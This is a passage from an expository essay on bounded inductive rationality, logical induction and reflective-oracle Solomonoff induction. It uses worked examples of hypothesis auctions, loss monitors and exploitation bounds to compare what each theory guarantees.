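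### How a boastful hypothesis loses its influence

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction before each decision. Every hypothesis has some wealth and bids either the reward it promises or all its wealth, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts the bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward.

Suppose Mr. S. can spend each afternoon in his office, which is worth 0.5 to him, or visit the dean, which is worth 0.2 after he pays for whatever the dean sells him. One hypothesis, Boaster, recommends visiting the dean and promises 0.9. Another, Modest, recommends staying in the office and promises 0.5. Boaster starts with a wealth of 2 and Modest with 1.

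| Day | Boaster bids | Modest bids | Mr. S. goes to | Reward | Boaster's wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | The dean | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | The dean | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | The dean | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | His office | 0.5 | 0.2 |

On day 3 Boaster still promises 0.9 but can afford to bid only 0.6, and by day 4 it can't outbid Modest. Modest pays 0.5 and earns 0.5, so it can go on winning. After three visits, Boaster's record of reward minus promise has fallen to 3 × (0.2 − 0.9) = −2.1. Mr. S. has overestimated his rewards by a total of 1.8, which equals the wealth Boaster has lost. He has earned 0.9 less than he would have by staying in his office.

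The agent also gives every hypothesis a small allowance, which the table leaves out. One rule that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest gives the ith hypothesis 1/(n × i²) in round n. If Boaster is second in the list, it receives 1/(4n) on day n. To outbid Modest again, it has to save another 0.3, which it then loses in a single visit. Because the allowance keeps shrinking, the day number has to grow about 3.3-fold between visits. After a visit on day 1,000, the next would come around day 3,300 and the one after that around day 11,000. Mr. S. never stops visiting the dean completely, but the average daily cost of the visits falls towards zero.

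The allowance also lets a hypothesis recover from bad luck. Suppose a hypothesis accurately promises 0.5 for a fair coin toss that pays 0 or 1. If it starts with a wealth of 1 and wins the first two auctions at 0.5 each, it has a 25% chance of losing everything in two tosses. If that happens, it can bid again once it has saved enough of its allowance.

This construction also gives one guarantee that holds at any date. If every hypothesis starts with nothing, the total amount by which the agent's estimates exceed its rewards can't be more than the total allowance it has handed out. Under the suggested rule, this limit is about 12.3 after 1,000 decisions and 23.7 after a million, or an average of 0.012 and 0.000024 per decision. The guarantee doesn't limit how much more the agent could have earned by choosing differently.

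### What this agent is safe from

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the agent can always quickly identify an option that guarantees some reward, it will earn at least that much on average in the long run. They interpret this as immunity to schemes for extracting money. For example, if walking away is always worth 0.5, an exploiter can't keep the agent's average reward below 0.5 forever.

The result protects Mr. S. only if he treats a complete round of trades as one decision, as he would also have to do with a no-regret algorithm. The theory considers the reward from the present decision and ignores its effects on later ones. If Mr. S. counted his satisfaction with each exchange as the reward, he would always receive the reward promised by a hypothesis that recommended trading with the dean, while he went round the ring forever. The theory also assumes that rewards are numbers on a single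 scale, so it does not justify his cyclic preferences.

It would help Ms. T. more. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a simpler version of the Adversarial Offer, in which one option always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program picks the certain option on this same problem, and 0 otherwise, so an agent that takes the uncertain option gets nothing. If a hypothesis recommends the certain option and promises 0.5, the agent always gets 0.5 by following it. By the same argument as for the digits of π, the agent learns to take the certain option nearly every time.

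An agent can't meet a no-regret standard in this problem without randomising. The agent that sensibly takes 0.5 has a regret of 0.5 every time, because the other option would have paid 1. Even when an agent can randomise, minimising regret can lower its earnings. In another of their examples, the first option pays ¼ + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent chooses it, and the second always pays p/4 more. An agent that always chooses the first earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while one that always chooses the second has no regret but earns only 0.25.

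A causal decision theorist would still choose the second option, because it pays more whatever p is. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally choose as evidential decision theory recommends in such cases. Defining rationality by what an agent actually earns therefore means taking a side in a dispute that consistent preferences and probabilities do not settle. Someone who thinks Ms. T. is right to buy the box will not accept the definition merely because following it would save her money.

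The definition also leaves open how two of these agents will behave when they play a game against each other repeatedly. They can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself by a single fixed action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, they can learn to cooperate. But the theory guarantees each agent only roughly the payoff it could have secured whatever the other did.

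### How the theories differ from a loss monitor

| | Loss monitor | Logical induction | Bounded inductive rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose results are in the account | The agent's | Each trader's | Each hypothesis's, when the agent tests it |
| What counts as exploitation | Paying for what the agent could have kept for free | A fast trader's possible gains are unlimited and its possible losses are not | Earning less on average, forever, than an easily found option guarantees |
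| Are early losses bounded? | Roughly by the trigger, unless one payment exceeds it | For each trader, but not by the same amount for all | No, only the average shortfall has to disappear |
| How it deals with luck | Can subtract it if the no-trade baseline is known | Luck averages out over endless trading | Luck averages out over repeated tests |

An agent's average loss can approach zero while its total loss keeps growing. Suppose an exploiter takes $1 from an agent on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After 10,000 days he has taken $100, an average of a cent a day. After a million days he has taken $1,000, an average of a tenth of a cent a day. Bounded inductive rationality allows this to continue forever. A logical inductor could not keep losing like this to a fast trader. Mr. S.'s loss monitor, with its trigger of $120, would stop the payments on day 14,400.

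The loss monitor has another advantage when the agent knows its no-trade baseline, because it can then detect a fee in a single round, however the lottery turns out. Neither theory includes a comparison with that baseline. In logical induction, luck can't produce exploitation in the long run, because Ville's inequality implies that a trader betting at fair prices has zero chance of unlimited winnings. On any particular day, though, a trader that is ahead may have found a real pattern or just been lucky.

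Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of how a reasoner's record can mislead. Sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each group depends on its own remote digit of π. All the sentences in a group are true if its digit is even and false if it is odd. Until someone computes the digit, 50% is the right probability for each sentence. But if the fifth group is true, then at least 10,000 of the first 11,111 sentences are true, and a reasoner that gave them all 50% looks badly calibrated. A monitor that counted these as 10,000 separate mistakes would raise a false alarm, since the reasoner has been wrong about only one digit.

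### The cost of computing

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their algorithm is impractical. It tries possible prices one set at a time and checks each set against every way the traded sentences could be true or false, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways for 300 sentences. It also can't concentrate on a question that someone needs answered. They hope that a version with simpler traders and approximate prices might work well in a limited field, much as practical forecasting methods borrow from ideal ones that no computer can run. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a possible use, in which a program that is still looking for a proof estimates how likely its opponent is to cooperate.

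The auction needs less computation. If there is a common limit on how fast the hypotheses' running time grows, the agent's own running time has to grow only slightly faster. It does have to grow faster, because a hypothesis with enough computing power to predict the agent's choice could always recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject it again and again without ever testing it, which violates the coverage condition. The agent can therefore satisfy the definition only for hypotheses that are computationally simpler than itself. Logical induction likewise protects only against fast traders. Neither guarantee covers the exploiter the victim has most reason to fear, one with much more computing power than the victim.

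Recent work shows what a reasoner could achieve without this restriction. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies a predictor that combines a vast range of hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. It relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. The predictor can learn a rule that covers only some of its data, such as "every second digit repeats the one before", even if the other digits follow no rule.

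Kusum also limits how many mistakes the predictor will make. If the rule's description takes K bits, the expected number of predictions that miss the rule's probability by more than ε is at most

(K + C) × ln(2) / (2ε²),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the rule. If K + C is 100, for example, the predictor should miss by more than 10 percentage points at most about 3,500 times. This is a limit on the number of mistakes and not a date by which they end, so the last one could still come after a million good predictions.

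The same proof limits what anyone can win by betting against the predictor. A likelihood ratio is also the wealth of an imaginary bettor, so someone whose strategy takes K bits to describe, given the predictor's forecasts, can multiply his stake by at most 2^(K+C), for some constant C. Ms. T. had no such protection when she bet on the dean's visitors, because she had ruled out the pattern they followed. But no ordinary program can carry out the predictor's calculations exactly. Some reflective oracles can be computed in the limit, but Mercier and colleagues' objection applies again, because nobody would know how close the answers were at any given time.
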